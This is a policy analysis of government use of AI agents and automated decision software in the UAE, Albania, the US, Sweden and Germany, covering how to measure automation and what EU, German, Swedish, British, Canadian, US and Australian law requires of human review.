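When the Cabinet approved the strategy in November 2026, it also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal entities can build and run their agents. A single National AI Gateway connects the agents to the available models. These include both commercial models and government-hosted open-source models, according to Al Hammadi's report on the platform. The strategy's target is to run at least 90 per cent of agentic systems inside secure government infrastructure. Two days after the approval, the government named the first 17 companies and organizations to join (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the local company Arabic.AI (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). The government therefore depends on outside suppliers for part of the platform.

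A shared gateway makes some kinds of protection easier. An administrator could withdraw a model that starts making mistakes from every ministry in one step, and auditors could examine activity from dozens of agencies in one place. The same access would let one office change the model or instructions used by every federal agent at once. With separate systems, that office would have to persuade or order each ministry's technical staff to make the change. FedAI could therefore reduce the number of people needed for a government-wide change, even though each ministry still runs its own services.

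The chain of command above the platform is short. In mid-2026 the government merged three bodies into a new AI and data authority, led by the minister of state for AI, that reports directly to the Cabinet, according to Gulf News' *Omar Al Olama tasked with leading the federal technology body*. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees the programme and chairs the ministerial council that reviews it. The Cabinet can also bind every agency, as it did in November when it instructed all federal entities to connect their services to Mira. According to Faisal, the agents will run under an "Agent Control Tower" that AI systems and human reviewers will continuously audit. Faisal does not explain who will run the tower or whether its staff can stop an agent.

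Much of this control was already concentrated. The tax commissioners who resisted Nixon could turn to Congress and the press, but a federal employee in the UAE has little independent press and no parliament with power over the Cabinet. Automation therefore removes a weaker check in Abu Dhabi than it would in Washington. It would still let the leadership carry out a decision in every ministry without waiting for 80,000 employees to learn about it.

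### Diella and Albania's public tenders

Albania announced even wider powers for an AI system than the UAE did, but has so far used almost none of them. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helps people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister and said it would take over decisions on public tenders and free them from corruption. Opposition members shouted over him in parliament, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

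Nearly a year later, IntelliNews still described handling tenders as something Diella would eventually do. Rama now talks of Diella helping to monitor state purchases and evaluate bids, which is closer to recommending than to deciding. The government promises that people will be able to audit Diella's decisions, but it has not fully explained how Diella would oversee a tender. People therefore still award Albania's public contracts, and no one has seen Diella use any legal power it gained from the title of minister.

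The agency that built Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), is under investigation for rigging tenders. In December 2025 a court placed its director and deputy director under house arrest, as Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors suspect the two officials of belonging to a criminal group that steered AKSHI's contracts to chosen companies. They accuse two businessmen of leading the group and using threats and violence to make competitors drop their appeals. According to IntelliNews, which draws on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets by August 2026. Prosecutors had charged the two officials, but nobody had been indicted. The tenders under investigation did not include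 Diella's development.

The case shows why software alone would not clean up procurement, though it does not show that anyone corrupted Diella. If the prosecutors are right, the group got its way partly by frightening rivals out of the process. Even a program that ranks bids fairly can rank only those that remain. The appeals the rivals dropped were also the means of correcting a wrong ranking, whether by a committee or a computer.

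An automated evaluator would also make AKSHI more powerful. Someone who wants to fix tenders at many ministries now has to influence many evaluation committees. With a single evaluator, whoever controls the scoring criteria could favour a company in every tender. Albania could limit this power by having an independent body control the criteria and publish each score, and having another agency run the software. Rival bidders could then check the scores and, if it were safe to do so, complain.

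### Benefits, medicine and permits in American states

American states have given software more real authority than Albania has, with far less publicity. The Kansas labour department replaced a system from the 1970s after calls jumped from 15,000 to 1.5 million a day during the pandemic. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the new platform took 29 months to build and decides claims ("auto-adjudication"), while staff concentrate on cases that need human judgement. The old system was available only 65 per cent of the time, so claimants have gained a lot. But it is unclear from this account whether the software can refuse a claim by itself, which is the crucial question after Michigan's experience with MiDAS.

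Nevada applied AI to the next step, appeals. In 2024 it hired Google to build a system that reads the record of an unemployment hearing and writes a ruling within minutes, a job that can take a referee hours. A referee then reviews the ruling before the state issues it. An appeal is often the first time a person examines a claimant's case, so if software writes both the original decision and the ruling on appeal, the referee's review is the only human check left.

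Utah went furthest when, in January 2026, it allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. The patient answers questions, and the software either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the scheme excludes strong painkillers and other commonly misused drugs. The state waived some of its own rules for Doctronic rather than taking over prescribing itself, so it can halt the scheme by withdrawing the waiver.

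Software for building permits usually does not make the final decision. After the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles, the city and county adopted an AI tool that checks house plans against building and zoning rules before the owner submits them. Officials still approve the plans. The tool mainly saves owners from waiting weeks to learn of a mistake they could have corrected at once. Dubai wants to automate the same task completely, which suggests that the degree of automation is as much a political choice as a technical one.

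### Medicare, contracts and regulations in Washington

Medicare, the US health-insurance programme for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states in January 2026. For certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, doctors must either seek approval in advance or face a review before payment. Private companies use AI to examine the requests. The rules require a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse, but they do not require one for every approval.

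Medicare pays these companies a share of the money their reviews save, so they have a financial reason to refuse requests, and they employ the clinicians who sign the refusals. Medicare tries to counter this by auditing the companies and adjusting their pay for quality, and doctors can resubmit rejected requests. Even so, the clinician's signature would be a stronger safeguard if the clinician worked for someone whose income did not depend on the decision.

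Federal staff have also used AI to choose which contracts to end. In early 2025 an engineer at DOGE, the team behind the Treasury payment dispute, wrote a program that used a language model to review Department of Veterans Affairs contracts. It labelled more than 2,000 as "munchable", meaning the model had classified them as dispensable. Reporters later obtained the code, which showed that the model received only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model also sometimes produced made-up contract values. The department said its employees reviewed the list before cancelling anything, so the program only recommended cancellations.

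That tool had little authority but may have had a large influence. One person with no background in health care wrote the instructions that defined what a hospital system could do without. Staff who received the list could reject items on it, but they had to review it quickly, and nobody asked them to look for useless contracts the program had missed. Whoever writes a recommendation can steer the outcome by choosing what people discuss, even if the discussion is honest.

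DOGE took a similar approach to regulations. By mid-2025 it had built a tool to find federal rules that the law did not require, aiming to remove about half of them, and the housing department had used it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules. To remove a regulation, an agency must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and give its reasons, which a court can reject as inadequate. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI could make such decisions harder to explain and defend. Courts may therefore be a stronger check than the official who signs, since a judge can ask for the agency's reasons even if nobody there has worked them out.

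### Ukraine and Shenzhen

Ukraine launched an AI assistant on its Diia portal in September 2025 that can issue an income certificate in a chat window. The assistant handles the request from start to finish but decides little, because the certificate only repeats what a register already contains. In China, the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" in early 2025, which format and check documents and route residents' requests. Futian assigns each one a human guardian who is responsible for its work, though this does not by itself ensure that the guardian can catch its mistakes.

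### Which steps governments handed over first

The table grades the main systems by what they do now. The last column lists who could change or halt each system in practice, inferred from who runs it and who authorized it.

| System | Grade today | Where a person still signs | Who could change or halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First UAE agents for procurement, tax and customer service | Drafts or recommends | Purchases, tax findings and replies | The agency that uses it; the Cabinet |
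| UAE work permits and quotas | Decides and executes | Exceptional cases | Labour ministry; the Cabinet |
| Diella, Albania | Chatbot with no known tender decisions | Every public contract | AKSHI; the prime minister |
| Kansas unemployment claims | Decides some claims | Claims that need judgement | State labour department |
| Nevada unemployment appeals | Decides subject to a signature | Every ruling | State employment agency |
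| Medicare's WISeR trial | Recommends refusals; may approve alone | Every refusal | Medicare; the companies for their own software |
| Utah prescription renewals | Decides and executes | Early renewals and referred patients | The state, by ending the waiver; the company |
| Veterans Affairs contract tool | Recommends | Every cancellation | Its author and the department |

Governments have mostly started by using AI agents to check documents, answer questions and grant routine requests. People still sign most refusals, appeal rulings, contract awards and new regulations. Starting with approvals makes sense because people rarely complain about wrongly getting a permit, but may go hungry or sue if they wrongly lose a benefit. As a result, these systems would not yet let a leader do most of what Nixon wanted from the IRS, such as auditing his political opponents. The UAE labour ministry's software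 comes closest because it can cancel permits as well as issue them.

Requiring a person to make every refusal does not prevent unfair treatment. Software that is only allowed to approve claims can still favour some applicants over others, as an adjusted quota formula would. An agency can also harm people without refusing them anything, by sending their claims to staff. Suppose the hypothetical housing agency pays almost all its claims automatically and employs ten people to decide the rest, at 100 claims each per week. If a manager changes the routing rule so that 30,000 tenants from certain districts need a human decision, the last of them will wait 30 weeks, even if the staff treat every claim fairly and no official signs a refusal.

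## Measuring how much government decision-making runs without a person

If the housing agency sent 30,000 of its million claims to ten overloaded officials, it could still truthfully report that software handled 97 per cent of claims. Governments that publish anything about automation usually publish a share like this one. Such shares show roughly how much routine work computers have taken over. But they depend heavily on what an agency counts as a decision, and readers can learn little from them about who could change the outcome.

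### Sweden's 121 million automated decisions

*Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), a report by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, is one of the few attempts to count automated decisions across a central government. No list of such decisions existed, so the auditors searched the annual reports, websites and budget papers of about 70 agencies with large caseloads. They then approached 20 agencies. Fourteen said they had software that made decisions about people or companies, and 13 answered a survey. These 13 agencies made about 148 million decisions in 2019. About 137 million of those came from 112 processes in which software could make the decision, and the software, none of which used AI, made 121 million of them with no official involved.

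By these totals, software made 88 per cent of the decisions in the 112 processes and 82 per cent of all decisions at the 13 agencies. Both shares leave out agencies with no automation, so the share for the whole Swedish state would be lower. The total of 148 million is only an estimate by the agencies, because they do not normally add up their decisions.

Riksrevisionen reports a third figure, an average of 69 per cent, apparently by calculating the automated share for each process and averaging the results. A process with a few thousand cases therefore counts as much as one with millions. Riksrevisionen infers from this average that officials decide almost a third of all cases, but by its own totals they decide about 12 per cent of the cases in these processes. The two figures differ because the largest processes are the most automated.

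The auditors looked closely at three kinds of decision. Software alone handled 56 per cent of parental-benefit decisions, about 90 per cent of income-tax returns and 56 per cent of learner's permits for drivers. Together, the three kinds account for only about 8 million of the 121 million automated decisions.

It can also be unclear whether an official was involved in a decision. When the software cannot finish a case, a Swedish caseworker may fix the problem and return the case to the software, which then issues the decision. A count of decisions issued by software would include this case, but a count of cases no official touched would not. The parental-benefit software never refuses anyone, so a caseworker makes every decision that gives a parent less than they asked for.

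There seems to be no newer Swedish count on the same scale. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) still described a rule-based process in *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026). The software pays when the information is complete and meets the rules, and otherwise passes the case to a caseworker. According to the agency's *Automatisering och AI i socialförsäkringen* (2026), inspectors have found that the agency could automate more steps, but that the design of the benefit rules, a shortage of reliable digital information and ageing IT systems hinder this.

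AI has meanwhile spread through Swedish agencies, though perhaps mostly for work other than decision-making. *Är myndigheterna rustade för AI-transformationen?* (Birath 2024), a survey for the trade union Akavia, found that just over half of the largest agencies used it. The survey counted an agency that used AI only to summarize documents the same as one that used it on every claim. The 2020 audit did not cover local government. *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues 2024) reports that about 10 per cent of municipalities use software robots in their work on social assistance.

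### German tax returns

Germany publishes the share of income-tax cases processed without an official working on them, which is a narrower figure and easier to interpret. The national figures come from Bundesregierung's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), the federal government's answer to questions in parliament. The federal government withheld the figures for individual states because it needs their consent to publish them, but Baden-Württemberg publishes its own, and those for 2022 to 2024 are in Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024*.

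| Year | Germany | Baden-Württemberg |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.9% | 12.61% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 12.88% |
| 2024 | 16.7% | 15.93% |
| 2025 | not reported | 18% |

In Baden-Württemberg, the 2024 share was about 747,000 of 4.7 million cases. The 2025 figure, 18 per cent, became public when opposition members of the state parliament wrote that the finance minister had credited AI systems with processing that share of returns. His ministry replied, in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), that AI processed none of them. A risk-management system had not flagged these returns for an official to check. The tax offices used AI only for tasks such as research and translating public documents.

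Germans filed 81 per cent of their income-tax returns electronically in 2024, but officials still worked on five out of six returns. Germany has therefore digitized most of its tax returns without automating most of the decisions on them. Sweden processes a much higher share without an official, probably largely because of pre-filled returns. Employers and banks send their figures directly to the Swedish Tax Agency, and many people only have to confirm them.

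The German share understates the software's reach, because the risk-management system also helps determine which returns an official sees. As with the housing agency's routing rule, someone who changed the system's criteria could affect far more than 18 per cent of taxpayers.

The German tax offices have also kept nearly all their staff. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of full-time posts fell by less than 1 per cent, to about 96,900, while the automated share rose by nearly four percentage points. The states' tax administrations increased their IT staff from about 3,400 in 2015 to nearly 4,800 in 2024. A German finance minister who wanted to misuse tax assessments would still need many people to cooperate, or at least not notice.

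### Decisions, money and judgement

An agency can look almost fully automated or mostly manual, depending on whether the measure counts decisions or money. In a hypothetical agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, software grants 95,000 heating vouchers worth €200 each, or €19 million in total. Caseworkers award the other 5,000 decisions' worth of support as home-repair grants averaging €15,200, or €76 million in total. The agency is 95 per cent automated by number of decisions but 20 per cent automated by money, because the vouchers account for €19 million of the €95 million awarded.

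Suppose also that 4,000 of the repair grants require judgement, such as whether a roof is dangerous enough to replace, and the rest follow clear rules. The agency now gives an AI agent the decisions on 2,000 of the grants that require judgement.

| Share handled without a person | Before the AI agent | After the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Of all decisions | 95% | 97% |
| Of the money awarded | 20% | 52% |
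| Of the decisions that need judgement | 0% | 50% |

The number of automated decisions barely changes, although half of the judgement has passed from caseworkers to software. A government that tracked only the first row would miss the change that matters most for control.

German business audits show that the gap between the share of cases and the share of money can be just as wide in practice. In 2024 auditors examined about 147,000 businesses and claimed €10.9 billion in extra tax, according to the Bundesregierung. Firms in the two smallest size classes accounted for 53 per cent of the audits but only 17 per cent of the extra tax. If tax offices automated only those audits, they could report that software carried out more than half of their audits, even though 83 per cent of the extra tax would still come from audits done by people.

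Money is a poor measure in other ways. A €200 voucher may matter more to a poor household than a repair grant does to a comfortable one. Weighting by money paid out would omit refusals, so the agency should use the amount claimed instead. Decisions about detention or residence can't be weighted by money. Weighting by judgement comes closest to measuring the power that caseworkers used to have, but somebody must first decide which cases need judgement. Agencies may also disagree about what counts as judgement, particularly once they have written a rule to replace it.

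The number of decisions is also easy to inflate. Suppose caseworkers approve 10,000 new benefit claims in January, and software renews each one every month for the rest of the year. If the agency counts every renewal as a decision, software made 110,000 of the 120,000 decisions, or 92 per cent. If it counts only the initial approvals, caseworkers made all the decisions. Neither method is dishonest, but a ministry with a target to meet, like those in the UAE, has a reason to count renewals.

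The measured error rate also depends on the unit counted. In 2016 the Swedish Social Insurance Agency checked 1,000 randomly chosen parental-benefit cases. It found mistakes in 10 per cent of the cases but 2 per cent of the days it had paid for. The share of cases is the better guide to how many parents might be asked to repay money, while the share of days is the better guide to how much public money was paid in error.

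### What public registers record

Several governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, now publish lists of the AI systems or algorithms they use.

| Register | What belongs in it | Main exemptions | How complete it is | Whether it records who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI use-case inventory | Federal agencies' uses of AI, updated every year | Individual defence and intelligence uses; software that only follows rules written by people | More than 1,700 uses in the 2024 inventory; in 2023 Congress's auditors reported gaps or errors at 15 of 20 agencies | In 2024 agencies had to state whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, but only for uses affecting rights or safety |
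| UK algorithmic transparency records | Central-government tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly | National security; details that would be harmful to release | 33 records in January 2025, with more since | Yes, in a written description of human decisions and review |
| Dutch algorithm register | Algorithms with a real effect on people, including simple rule-based ones | Some police and security uses | In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found only 5 per cent of 433 government AI systems in it | Yes, in a written description of human involvement |

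The American exemption for rule-based software is the most important one here. If Sweden had used the same definition in 2019, its inventory would have listed none of the software behind the 121 million automated decisions. The definition would also have excluded Robodebt's averaging formula. Congress wanted an inventory of AI, and the law provides one, but it doesn't measure how much of the federal government runs without staff. The inventory also leaves out state governments, which run unemployment insurance and issue most professional licences.

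All three registers list systems, and one system may make ten decisions a year while another makes ten million. In the Swedish audit, three agencies with 46 of the 112 processes made 80 per cent of the automated decisions. The British template includes a question about how often officials use a tool, which would allow a rough total if every department answered precisely. Departments also describe human review in the template, which is more informative than a yes or no, but they can truthfully write that an official reviews each case without stating how often the official disagrees with the tool.

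A register could still help people who do not know that software decides their cases. *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*, by Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, reports a survey of about 1,800 Swedes in late 2024. Only 23 per cent knew that computers make some public decisions, although Swedish agencies had been automating decisions for about fifty years. When Riksrevisionen asked the 13 agencies whether they told people about automated decisions, six said no. One reason they gave was that how a decision is made should not affect whether people regard it as valid.

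### Measures closer to control

Other numbers would show more directly whether automation has concentrated power. Governments could easily calculate most of them, but none seems to publish them routinely.

| Measure | What it would show | Where figures exist |
|---|---|---|
| People needed to change a rule | How few people could redirect many decisions | No regular publication known |
| People able to halt the system | How many could stop a harmful change | No regular publication known |
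| Time to resume manual work | Whether the agency can afford to switch the software off | Occasional remarks in audits, as in Sweden |
| Override rate | How often reviewers change the software's result | Some research, audits and court cases |
| Share of automated decisions checked afterwards | Whether anyone would notice a mistake | Partial information in the Swedish audit |

The first measure needs a careful definition, because almost anyone on a software team can change something. An agency could report the smallest number of people whose approval is enough to alter 1 per cent of its decisions. For the fraud cutoff described earlier, that number was one. An agency might raise its number by adding signatures from people who never read what they sign, so the count should include only approvers who can refuse without risking their jobs.

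Agencies do not always make clear who is responsible for their automated decisions. Auditors found clear responsibility at the Swedish Social Insurance Agency and the Transport Agency, but not at the Tax Agency. The Tax Agency's internal rules had not delegated automated income-tax decisions to anyone, so the agency concluded that its director-general was formally responsible for them. In practice, each unit looked after its own part of the process, and nobody was responsible for the whole.

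Swedish tax rules once required a reassessment to name the official who made it, which stopped the agency from automating that step. Sundberg and colleagues describe a later change that drops this requirement for automatic decisions. The change makes reassessments faster, but it also means that a taxpayer or an investigator questioning an automatic decision has no named official to start with.

An agency should count the people who can halt suspensions separately from those who can halt payments. It should also test whether they actually can, for instance by asking one of them without warning to pause the system outside office hours.

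Sweden's learner's permits show why the time to resume manual work matters. Managers at the Transport Agency told the auditors that they did not have enough caseworkers to process the permits by hand. Software made about 198,000 of these decisions in 2019. If a caseworker could decide 20 a day on 220 working days a year, the agency would need about 45 more people to do the same work. A government could hire that many, but they would need training, and applicants would wait in the meantime. Long queues had already built up that year when the IT systems ran slowly. A manager who suspects an error in software like this therefore has a strong reason to leave it running while somebody investigates.

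An agency could measure its recovery time by switching the software off for a day and recording how many cases its staff complete. Like a fire drill, which most offices accept, the test would interrupt work. It would also cost money and delay some decisions, so it suits permits better than emergency payments.

Override rates are the most widely available of these figures, but they are easy to misread. A low rate may mean the software is accurate or that reviewers approve whatever it proposes. At ICE, the rate fell because headquarters had rewritten the tool so that its recommendations matched supervisors' decisions. Override rates also cover only cases that reach a reviewer, so they would not apply to any of Sweden's 121 million automated decisions.

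For those decisions, the share that somebody checks afterwards is more useful. Ten of the 13 Swedish agencies told the auditors that they checked random samples of past decisions, and all but one had found wrong automated decisions at some point. But the three agencies that the auditors examined closely checked their officials' work more thoroughly than their software's:

- The Social Insurance Agency took automated decisions out of its regular payment checks in mid-2020, and by October it had not started the targeted checks meant to replace them.
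- The Tax Agency left returns that people had accepted without changes out of its sample for estimating errors.
- The Transport Agency stopped sampling fully automated permits in 2018 because its samples had never turned up a mistake.

The Transport Agency's reasoning is sensible if programming errors are the only danger, since software that works correctly will normally continue to do so, but it is less convincing if someone might change the rules. A small random sample every month would cost little and could reveal an unannounced change, if people outside the software team drew it.

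Publishing some of this information could help cheats or attackers. Riksrevisionen kept the details of the Tax Agency's manual checks out of its report because they were confidential. The risk is a good reason to hide the criteria that select a return for checking, or the names of the people who can switch off a payment system, but a much weaker reason to hide how many such people there are, or how long the agency would need to manage without its software.

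## What the law requires of human review

Swedish law lets national agencies leave decisions to software. Germany allows this only where a statute permits it, and its general rule excludes decisions that involve discretion. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal system could do serious harm. Nearly all these rules protect individuals from wrong decisions in their own cases, but few limit who may change how the system decides all cases.

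| Law or policy | When a person must be involved | What that person must be able to do | Main exemptions | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with significant effects, unless a law, a contract or consent allows full automation | Change the result | National security; police follow separate rules | Data-protection authorities and courts |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | While a high-risk AI system is in use | Understand, override and stop the system | Military, defence and national security | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems |
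| Germany | When no statute allows automation or, in general, when the decision involves discretion | Decide the case | Tax and social-security offices have their own rules | Courts |
| Sweden | No general requirement | Decide cases the software cannot | None needed | Courts and the parliamentary ombudsman |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | When someone asks for it after a significant automated decision; earlier for some sensitive data | Reconsider the decision in a meaningful way | Intelligence services; police can delay some safeguards | Data-protection regulator |
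| Canada: federal directive | Final decisions at the two highest of four impact levels | Make the final decision | National-security systems; provinces | Treasury Board; Federal Court |
| US: memo M-25-21 | While "high-impact" AI is in use | Intervene; hear appeals where appropriate | National-security systems; intelligence agencies; states | Agencies themselves and the White House budget office |
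| Australia | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Courts, tribunals and the ombudsman |

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit clearly counts. An organization can still fully automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorizes it and contains suitable safeguards.

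Governments mostly rely on the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR that allows automated decisions when a law authorizes them. *Striking the Balance* (Enqvist, 2023), a study of Swedish social insurance, concludes that benefits agencies can use this exception extensively. Article 22 explicitly grants a right to human intervention only when the automated decision is based on consent or a contract. When a statute authorizes the decision, that statute must provide the safeguards, though the GDPR's preamble says these should include human intervention. The legislature that permits automation therefore also has considerable influence over how much human review people get.

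The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, gave a loan applicant a score, and a lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender usually can't explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

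The case concerned a private contract, but its reasoning probably extends to government. If a fraud office scores housing claims and a separate payments office suspends nearly everyone who scores above 90, the score itself could count as the decision, and the fraud office would need legal authority for it. This puts legal responsibility closer to the control point than a test that looks only at the official who signs. But the Court gave no percentage for "strongly", so an agency whose staff reject one score in ten can't be sure whether its scores count as decisions.

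In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, mainly by making it easier to automate decisions about contracts. An early draft from the member states appeared to have dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament still had to agree its own before talks could begin (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

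### Article 14 and its postponement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including those that only support a human's decision. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must design it so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer, such as a benefits agency, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who gets essential public benefits, along with many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Like the American inventory of AI uses, the Act generally leaves out software that only follows rules written by people.

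These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the European Union's "digital omnibus" package, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses above and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

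Public bodies may have even longer to comply. A system already in service on the starting date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches a benefits agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before Article 14 applied, while one that launches a new design two months later would have to comply at once. The law firm Cooley points out that the grace period applies to a system's type and model. An agency could buy a product in 2029 and still benefit if someone had lawfully put the same design into use before the starting date. The grace period also gives agencies a reason to delay improvements that might count as a significant change.

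Even once it applies, Article 14 may put the main duty on the wrong organization. It requires providers to help reviewers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this bias has organizational as well as technical causes and arises in the organization using the system. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the agency decides whether a reviewer gets 20 cases a day or 200. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on the software requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been, which is often unknown.

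Supervision will be divided similarly. The EU's AI Office will supervise a system if the same company or group built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, except in areas such as border control. A national authority will supervise the agency that uses the system. Each member state also decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies.

### National laws on full automation

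Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, allows a fully automated decision if another legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. An allowance that depends only on income could qualify, but a permit for a café to put tables on the pavement normally could not, because the authority has discretion over whether to grant it.

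German tax offices have broader permission to automate and can issue assessments automatically unless there is a reason for an official to examine the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a free-text field provided for this purpose on the return. Anyone who thinks their circumstances do not fit the form can therefore have a person review their case before the decision, without having to appeal afterwards.

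Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act simply permits automated decisions. Enqvist finds no explicit formal restriction on automating decisions about any kind of social-security benefit. The limits come from agencies' ordinary duties, such as applying the law correctly and giving reasons, which software may be unable to meet. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency decided about 99 per cent of dental-subsidy cases automatically but left the assessment of a sick person's capacity for work to its staff, because that requires individual judgement. Swedish practice resembles the German rule, but in Sweden the agency mostly decides what to automate and could change this without asking parliament.

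The UK moved towards the Swedish approach in February 2026, when the central data-protection provisions of its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. An organization may now automate most significant decisions if it tells the people affected, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what is meaningful, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. A government with a reliable majority could therefore declare cursory review sufficient.

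In Canada, whether a person must review a decision depends on how much harm it could do. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, revised in 2025, applies to most federal departments and sets four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Each department rates its own system through a questionnaire, so it has an incentive to play down the risks. But it must publish the results, which lets outsiders dispute them.

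In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo M-25-21 covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. As under the SCHUFA test, a signature at the end does not by itself exempt the system. Agencies had a year to introduce human oversight, testing and impact assessments for such systems, or stop using them. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements, the memo gives claimants no right to sue, and a president can withdraw it without Congress's approval. The memo does not cover state benefit offices, for which the Constitution matters more. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, the Supreme Court has required a hearing before a state cuts off welfare payments.

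Many separate Australian laws allow a computer to make decisions, and some treat those decisions as the responsible official's own. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework, with routes to review, plain-language explanations and independent scrutiny of the rules in the software. The government began consulting on such a framework in November 2024. A narrower reform, which doesn't provide for human review, begins on 10 December 2026. Organizations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will then have to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs.

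### One click for 200 refusals

Suppose a city's AI agent examines applications for street-trading permits and refuses 200 in a week. An official selects all 200 and clicks "confirm". The log records that the list was open for 40 seconds, an average of a fifth of a second per refusal.

Under the GDPR this is almost certainly a solely automated decision. Guidelines from the European data-protection authorities treat a decision that way if someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result. The SCHUFA ruling supports the same conclusion, since the official relied only on the agent. The city would therefore need a law that authorizes the automation. In Germany the refusals would probably be unlawful, because street-trading permits normally involve discretion. In Britain they could be lawful, but the city would have to treat all 200 as automated and offer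 each applicant a human review. In Sweden, where municipal law also permits automated decisions, the click would make little legal difference. These data-protection rights belong to individuals, so a company that lost its permit could not use them.

The AI Act would probably not help a street trader even after 2027. Ordinary trading permits are not on its list of high-risk uses, and the European Union's 2026 amendments mention tools that score permit applications as an example of bias in AI systems that are not on that list. If the 200 people had applied for residence permits, Article 14 would apply. The agent would have to let the official reverse each refusal, but the article does not expressly ban a button that confirms them all.

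In the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to waive interest on his debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The same reasoning could undo 200 refusals that no official had thought about, unless a statute let the computer decide. But it also meant Pintarich could not rely on the letter, so requiring a human mental process does not always protect the individual.

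The single click shows little by itself about whether a human made the decisions. If the official had spent five minutes on each file beforehand, or almost 17 hours in total, all 200 would be human decisions, however the official recorded them. A quick check could also be enough when the rule is simple. If every applicant had failed to send a required insurance certificate, an official could go down a list of missing documents in a few minutes and still know why each person was refused.

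Checking a sample is harder to classify. Suppose the official carefully reads 20 of the 200 files and finds no mistakes. If 20 of the 200 refusals were wrong, a random sample of 20 files would miss all of them only about 11 per cent of the time. If four were wrong, it would miss them all about 65 per cent of the time. The sample is good evidence about whether the agent makes many mistakes, but no official has read the other 180 people's applications, and each of those people has an individual right under Article 22.

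Under the GDPR, the city must be able to show that it complied, so it should record which files the official opened and which results the official changed. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. In the permit case, a log could prove that the official's account had permission to click "confirm" without proving that the official had legally decided anything.

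### Rules for changing the whole system

A right to human review does not determine who may write the agent's instructions. If all 200 traders obtain a human review and win, the city must issue their permits, but the agent can refuse another 200 traders the following week for the same reason. Robodebt similarly kept producing debts after tribunals had rejected its method.

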